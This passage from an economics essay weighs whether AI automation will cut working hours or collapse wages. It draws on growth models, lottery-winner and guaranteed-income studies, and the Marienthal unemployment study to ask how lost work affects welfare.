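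The comparison with horses is a worse guide to how people would live, because people, unlike horses, can own shares, vote for pensions and buy things from one another. But savings and votes protect a person's income without making employers need their labour. The comparison is most worrying for people who have only their work to sell and live in countries with weak welfare states.

Horses also remained in demand long after steam engines appeared. Early railways needed them to haul goods to and from stations, and horses lost that work only when motor vehicles could do it.

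### Tasks that still need people

Many economists expect people to keep a role like the one horses had at railway stations. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call tasks that hold back production "weak links". They ask how much output would rise if machines did some tasks in unlimited quantities and nothing else changed:

output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

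Here s is the share of national income that now pays for those tasks, and σ measures how easily tasks can replace one another. With σ set at 0.3, unlimited software, which is 2 per cent of the US economy, would raise output by less than 1 per cent. Unlimited cognitive work, which is a third of the economy, would raise it by about 19 per cent. The result is sensitive to σ, and at 0.75 unlimited cognitive work would more than triple output.

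Their model has three possible long-run outcomes. If machines eventually do every task, the labour share falls to zero. If the human tasks dwindle but never disappear, capital's share stays at around 36 per cent. If a few per cent of tasks always need people, capital's share falls to zero and workers receive almost everything, because machines are so abundant that owning them brings in next to nothing.

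If people remain necessary for 5 per cent of tasks and machines do the rest in unlimited quantities, output rises about 3.6-fold by Jones and Tonetti's formula. If workers' share of income also rises from 60 to nearly 100 per cent, their pay rises sixfold. With the long-run elasticity of −0.15, a 40-hour week would shrink to about 31 hours. The last few tasks that machines cannot do could therefore determine whether productivity growth continues to bring more free time, as it has historically.

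However, even if some tasks remain for people, workers gain only if capital grows fast enough to keep labour scarce. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages had already collapsed when 9 per cent of tasks still needed people, because there were too few machines to create enough demand for labour in those tasks.

People must also be able to do the remaining work. Jones and Tonetti's examples of this work include looking after a confused patient at night, rewiring a building and running a kindergarten. Their forecasts treat workers as interchangeable, but an accountant can't quickly become an electrician, and many new electricians would push down electricians' pay. When Korinek and Suh allow for different skills, a shrinking group of stars can earn ever more while most workers lose.

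### Would people pay for human company?

Some work might stay human because customers want a person to do it. Trammell considers this possibility in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He starts with a person whose well-being depends on machine-made goods (K) and human services (L):

well-being = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of well-being and human services only one. Yet if L stays at 1 while K grows, spending shifts towards people:

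| Machine-made goods (K) | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Once people have plenty of machine-made goods, more of them are worth almost nothing, while human service stays scarce.

The essay nevertheless concludes that the labour share will probably fall towards zero, because people keep inventing new goods. Original Coca-Cola had more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth now, although Americans buy far more soda. Competitors developed many new drinks rather than flooding the market with one. AI could similarly develop many new kinds of entertainment and companionship. Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are also already low, at under 0.6 per cent of US output.

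Customers' time is another limit. Many people might skip even a free concert if machines offered a better way to spend the evening. One-to-one services take as much of the customer's time as the worker's. If adults averaged 25 hours a week providing such services, about the current world average for all work, they would also have to average 25 hours a week receiving them. This limit doesn't apply to cooks and furniture makers, and it is tighter for teachers and musicians because each serves many people at once.

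None of these models predicts working hours. The last column of this table assumes that people respond to pay roughly as they have in the past:

| Model | Wages | Labour share | Probable effect on hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh, machines do everything | Collapse, then stay flat | Falls towards zero | Longer for people without capital, if they can find work |
| Restrepo | Level off | Falls towards zero | Little further decline except among owners |
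| Forethought | Could rise or fall | Probably falls towards zero | Depends on who owns capital |
| Jones and Tonetti, some tasks stay human | Keep rising | Rises towards 100 per cent | Continued decline |

### Slow adoption and failed predictions

Economists who expect firms to adopt AI slowly often cite electricity. Factories finished switching to it only in the 1940s, as Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870, through the arrival of electricity, engines and computers.

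Slow adoption could prevent a fall in wages, not just postpone it, because it gives owners time to build enough machines to keep labour scarce. With the parameter values in Korinek and Suh's model, wages keep growing in the long run as long as machines take over less than 18 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. This holds only if some tasks always remain for humans and no fixed resource limits growth; otherwise, slow adoption only delays the collapse in wages.

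Past predictions that machines would end particular kinds of work are another reason for caution. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that there are now more radiologists than there were then, and that their pay is higher. Radiologists do much more than read scans, so a machine that does three quarters of their tasks can make the rest more valuable. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers if AI does their whole job. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* adds that farm machinery replaced most jobs in the economy while labour continued to thrive.

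These cases show that forecasters often underestimate how much of a job people still have to do after a machine takes over part of it. They are much weaker evidence about an economy in which machines can do all the work, because displaced farm workers still had other jobs to move into.

### Signs that the link is weakening

Economic growth will be a poor early sign of whether machines will eventually do everything. Jones and Tonetti find that if automation continues at its historical pace, growth looks the same for about 75 years either way. The US labour share has been declining since the 1980s, according to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026), so a further fall would not by itself show that AI had changed anything.

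Pay in particular occupations would be more informative. If Restrepo is right, wages for work that AI can do will follow the cost of computing, so translators' pay per page, for instance, would fall whenever machine translation of the same quality became cheaper. Pay in jobs that AI can't do matters as much. If electricians' and carers' wages rise as AI spreads, people are still a bottleneck, but if those wages fall because displaced workers crowd in, people are in the same position as the handloom weavers were.

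Employment can be an earlier but less certain warning sign. In *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report that an employment gap for young workers in jobs highly exposed to AI has widened to 19 per cent, although they find no widespread displacement. Such a gap could mean employers need fewer beginners, but it doesn't show that pay has stopped following productivity.

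The share of the economy spent on AI is a further test. In Jones's figures, information technology's share of the US economy has stayed between roughly 3 and 4.5 per cent since 1985, because prices fell as fast as use grew. If AI's share keeps rising while its price falls, even after the present boom in data-centre construction ends, AI is probably replacing labour rather than being limited by the work that still needs people.

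Statisticians could also publish working hours separately for people with and without income from capital. If people with investments retire early while people without them take second jobs, average hours may keep falling even though most workers have gained no free time.

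## Whether lost work becomes welfare

Even if a forecast that AI will cut working hours is correct, people could end up better or worse off. Economists often estimate the change in welfare using leisure-adjusted consumption, which is consumption plus a money value for free time gained or lost. Voth used it to show that longer hours had cancelled most of the gains of early industrialization. The result depends on the value assigned to an hour of free time, which is usually an hour's pay.

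### How economists price free time

The economist Gary Becker made the case for valuing unpaid time at the wage, since someone who takes an hour off gives up an hour's pay. *Time Use and Household-Centric Measurement of Welfare in the Digital Economy* (2021) contrasts this with a rival method that gives very different estimates.

In *Is Growth Obsolete?* (1973), Nordhaus and Tobin used the wage to build a "measure of economic welfare" for the United States. They started with consumption, added leisure and unpaid work, and subtracted costs such as commuting and the unpleasantness of city life. Leisure made up 62 per cent of the total in 1929, so how they priced it matters more than any other choice they made.

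They also had to decide whether an hour of leisure or housework becomes more valuable over time. If technology has improved free time and housework as much as paid work, welfare per head rose by 124 per cent between 1929 and 1965. If it has improved neither, welfare rose by 18 per cent. Their preferred version assumes that housework improved but leisure did not, and gives a rise of 42 per cent.

Between 1929 and 1935, during the Great Depression, net national product per head fell by 22 per cent, but measured welfare per head rose by 8 per cent in the preferred version. Extra leisure, worth $365 a head in 1958 prices, accounts for the whole rise. Nordhaus and Tobin wrote that welfare could rise while output fell if people made "voluntary choices" to work less. But many Americans were out of work or on short weeks in 1935, and few of them had chosen to be.

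*Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow, 2010) combines consumption, leisure, mortality and inequality in one measure of welfare. Including inequality helps in studying displacement, because layoffs concentrate the loss of income on a few people. But the measure assumes that leisure at each age stays fixed, and Jones and Klenow warn in their online appendix (2016) that it therefore handles transitions poorly. A wave of layoffs would be such a transition.

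### The same lost hours at two prices

The wage is a reasonable value for an hour of free time if the worker could have sold that hour and decided to keep it. It is too high for someone who has lost a job and would gladly take another at the same pay, because she wouldn't want the job if her free time were worth as much as the wage. The lowest wage she would accept is a better estimate of what her free time is worth.

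Suppose ten people each work 40 hours a week at $20 an hour. Their employer offers everyone four hours off a week for $80 less pay, and all ten accept. The free time must be worth more than $80 to each of them, say $100. Suppose instead that the employer dismisses one of the ten. She would have taken any job paying more than $8 an hour, so her 40 free hours are worth $320 to her.

| | Ten people choose four hours off | One person loses her job |
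|---|---|---|
| Hours lost | 40 | 40 |
| Pay lost | $800 | $800 |
| Value of free time at the wage | $800 | $800 |
| Value of free time to those who have it | $1,000 | $320 |
| Change in welfare | +$200 | −$480 |

The shorter week makes people better off, while the dismissal makes one person much worse off. An economist who values the free time at the wage will miss this difference and find no change in welfare in either case. The same difference applies to Tabarrok's three-day week and 40 per cent unemployment.

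If AI does the dismissed worker's 40 hours of work at almost no cost, the firm saves $800 a week. It could pay her $480 to make up for her loss and still keep $320. This arithmetic implies that displacement is harmful only if nobody compensates the people who lose their jobs, but it assumes that a job provides nothing except pay.

### What lottery winners do with their time

Lotteries show how much free time people choose when they can afford more of it, because a prize raises income without changing hourly pay. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues studied about 200,000 Swedish players in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017). They compared people who had the same chance of winning a large prize. One group, for example, was 1,509 savers who had each won exactly one prize in the same December 1990 draw, where luck determined the amount.

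A prize of a million kronor, about $140,000, reduced annual earnings by 5.5 per cent, the working week by 1.3 hours, and the share of people with significant earnings by two percentage points. The fall in earnings began almost at once and lasted more than ten years. Winners were no more likely than others to change employer or occupation, so most seem to have kept the same job and worked a little less.

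Cesarini and colleagues also fitted a model to these results. It implies that a general rise in pay would leave Swedes' hours almost unchanged, because the income and substitution effects nearly cancel. The historical elasticity of −0.15 implies a larger response, which fits the view that laws and unions helped shorten the week.

Americans respond more strongly to lottery wins. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, used the tax records of 90,731 people of working age who had won at least $30,000. They compared winners with people who won in later years. Winning reduced winners' annual earnings by about $3,800, or 11 per cent. For each extra dollar of unearned income, households earned 50 cents less, paid 10 cents less tax on their earnings and consumed 60 cents more.

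For every $100 won, households in the top quarter of incomes cut their earnings by $3.10 a year, compared with $1.30 in the bottom quarter. The tax records don't include hours, so part of the fall could reflect a move to easier, worse-paid work rather than more free time. Golosov and colleagues find smaller effects in European studies, even with the same measures, and warn against applying one country's estimate to another.

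### A thousand dollars a month

Lottery players may differ from the people who would receive a public income. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, tested payments directly. From November 2020, two charities in Texas and Illinois gave 1,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 an unconditional $1,000 a month for three years. Another 2,000 people, chosen at random from the same pool, got $50 a month. The larger payment raised average household income by about 40 per cent.

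| Study | Money received | Weekly hours | Person's own earnings or income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cesarini and colleagues | Prize of about $140,000 | −1.3 | −5.5% |
| Golosov and colleagues | Prizes worth about $8,000 a year on average | Not measured | −11% |
| Vivalt and colleagues | $1,000 a month for three years | −1.3 | −5% |

Recipients in the trial were also 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job. Their partners reduced their hours by about as much as the recipients did, and household income excluding the payments fell by 28 cents for each dollar received.

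Participants recorded their days in a phone app. Most of the freed time went to leisure, and the rest mainly to travel and other activities. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise, job search or self-improvement. The payments did not lead to better jobs. Younger recipients may have studied a little more, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm this.

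Recipients reported greater well-being in the first year, but the gain had disappeared by the second. The first year fell during the pandemic, when extra money may have been especially helpful. Some research on lottery winners has found lasting improvements, so people may not always get used to having more money and time.

Vivalt and colleagues see the fall in hours as evidence that people place a high value on time away from work, since the programme did not penalize earning. That is a fair reading, but recipients had limited choice over their hours. At the start of the trial, 44 per cent of those with jobs wanted either more or fewer hours than they had. Most of the reduction came from people having no job rather than working a shorter week, and some of them might have preferred a four-day week if an employer had offered one.

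### An income paid from AI profits

Suppose a government taxed AI companies' profits to pay every adult $12,000 a year for life. If people responded like the average American lottery winner, each would earn about $6,000 less a year. At the trial's rate of 28 cents per dollar, earnings would fall by about $3,400 for each $12,000 paid. *Income effects on labor supply* (Mankiw, 2021) quotes an earlier version of the American lottery study, which concluded that a basic income would have a large effect on earnings and tax rates.

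Tax rates would matter less if the money came from AI profits rather than wages. The fall in earnings would not in itself be a loss of welfare, because people would have chosen the free time over the pay, like the ten workers who took four hours off.

The many smaller trials are weak evidence that such payments don't reduce work. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026) counts at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 randomized pilots with published results on employment, the payments raised the share of people with jobs by 0.8 percentage points on average. But only four of those 30 paid 500 or more people. Across all the pilots, recipients got about $12,000 each in total, which is a third of what Vivalt's participants received and too little for most people to give up a job.

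Even three years may be too short to show how people would respond to a permanent income. As the end of the trial approached, recipients looked harder for work, and the gap in employment between them and the comparison group may have begun to close. A lifelong income would give them no such reason to return to work. However, standard theory predicts that recipients would spread the temporary money over their lifetimes, saving about 90 per cent of it and spending only about $95 more a month. They seem to have saved very little, so their response may be closer to the effect of a permanent income than the three-year limit suggests.

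These studies also paid a few people while everyone around them went on working as before. A trial with 1,000 recipients can't measure what would happen if every adult got the money. Employers might have to pay more for unpleasant jobs, rents might rise, and people might enjoy their free time more if their friends had it too.

The biggest difference from AI displacement is that lottery winners and trial participants could keep their jobs, and most did. They gave up only the work worth least to them. A displaced worker with the same $12,000 would lose the whole job and have about a third of the $34,500 in wages that the average American winner earned before winning. The small, voluntary reductions in these studies therefore don't show how people would cope without any work.

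### Marienthal

The best-known study of people who lost all their work comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village that depended on one textile factory, which closed in 1929. When researchers arrived in late 1931, about three quarters of the families were living on unemployment relief, and incomes had fallen to about a quarter of their former level. According to Migrant Knowledge (2020), the team gathered records on 478 families and time sheets from 80 people.

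Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel found in *Marienthal* that men with unlimited free time did less of almost everything. The researchers had expected people to get some benefit from the time, even in poverty. Villagers borrowed fewer library books than before, and of 100 men, 88 were not wearing a watch. One man, asked to account for each hour of his day, wrote "In the meantime midday comes around" for the late morning.

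The researchers classified how 100 men had spent a morning. Thirty-five had been idle, 14 had sat in the Workmen's Club, and 31 had done nothing beyond small chores such as fetching water. Only 12 had done a lot of housework. The team also hid at a window and watched people walk along the main street. Two thirds of the men stopped at least twice, compared with about one in six women.

The women had lost factory jobs too, but they still had homes to run. Jahoda and colleagues called them "merely unpaid, not really unemployed". Many used to work an eight-hour shift and then do housework late into the night, so their days were now physically easier. They still wanted to go back to the factory, and several said money was not the only reason, including a 29-year-old who said that stuck at home "one isn't really alive".

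The study had no earlier survey of the same people for comparison, and sixty villagers, probably the more energetic ones, had already left. Clavey (2019) shows that the study grew out of debates among Austrian Marxists about the future of the working class. This background is a reason for caution about labels such as "apathetic", but it casts less doubt on the counts of people stopping in the street.

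More recent evidence shows that unemployed people's days are less empty. *Time Use, Emotional Well-Being and Unemployment* followed unemployed workers in New Jersey as they found jobs. When they started work, their time on housework and similar tasks dropped sharply, and their leisure fell as well. They had therefore been using part of their extra time productively, so it would be wrong to count all of it as leisure.

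### Is idleness the problem?

People often reply that unemployment harms people through poverty and shame rather than through free time itself. If so, a generous income could prevent much of the damage from AI displacement, especially if joblessness became too common to be shameful.

Marienthal gives this reply some support. The researchers sorted families by their attitude and compared their monthly incomes, adjusted for the size of the family:

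| Attitude | Income per adult equivalent (schillings a month) |
|---|---|
| Unbroken | 34 |
| Resigned | 30 |
| In despair | 25 |
| Apathetic | 19 |

A difference of five schillings could decide whether parents had their children's shoes repaired or kept the children at home. Jahoda and colleagues also suspected that despair would begin at a higher income in places where only some people had lost their jobs, because families compare themselves with their neighbours. Unemployment may therefore be easier to bear when it is shared, as it was in Marienthal, but most of the men there still drifted through the day.

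The women's sense of loss is harder to explain by poverty or idleness. They were busy, and they said they missed more than their wages, because the factory had also given them company and a reason to leave the house.

Surveys of life satisfaction also suggest that lost income is only part of the harm. *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (Winkelmann and Winkelmann, 1998) followed the same Germans over several years and found that losing a job reduced men's satisfaction by far more than the fall in income could explain. If so, a payment of $480 a week would not fully compensate the dismissed worker in the example.

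Retirement helps separate the effects of idleness from those of stigma, because nobody expects retired people to look for a job. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, found that unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they retired. They had no job before or after, so idleness can't explain the change. The most likely explanation is that they were no longer failing to do what others expected of them, though they may also have been relieved to stop applying for jobs.

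Shorter weeks provide another test because they give people free time without taking away their jobs. Most women at Kellogg's who had worked both schedules preferred the six-hour day, even though the company had imposed it and it usually cut their pay. Evidently, people can welcome free time they did not choose if they keep their job, their colleagues and most of their pay. Workers on Germany's short-time scheme also keep these, but they can lose many more hours and may worry that their jobs will soon disappear.

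This evidence favours sharing the remaining work over paying some people to do none. Where that isn't possible, early retirement could spare older workers much of the harm, provided the pension is adequate. It would be much harder to give a 25-year-old the status of a retired person. In Marienthal, the researchers offered a pair of trousers as the prize in an essay contest for young people on how they saw their future, and only fifteen entered. The five apprentices planned careers in their trade, while the others wrote about socialism or world revolution and said nothing about their own lives. Fifteen essays are thin evidence, but they suggest that young people without work may lose the ability to plan a future, which a monthly payment might not restore.
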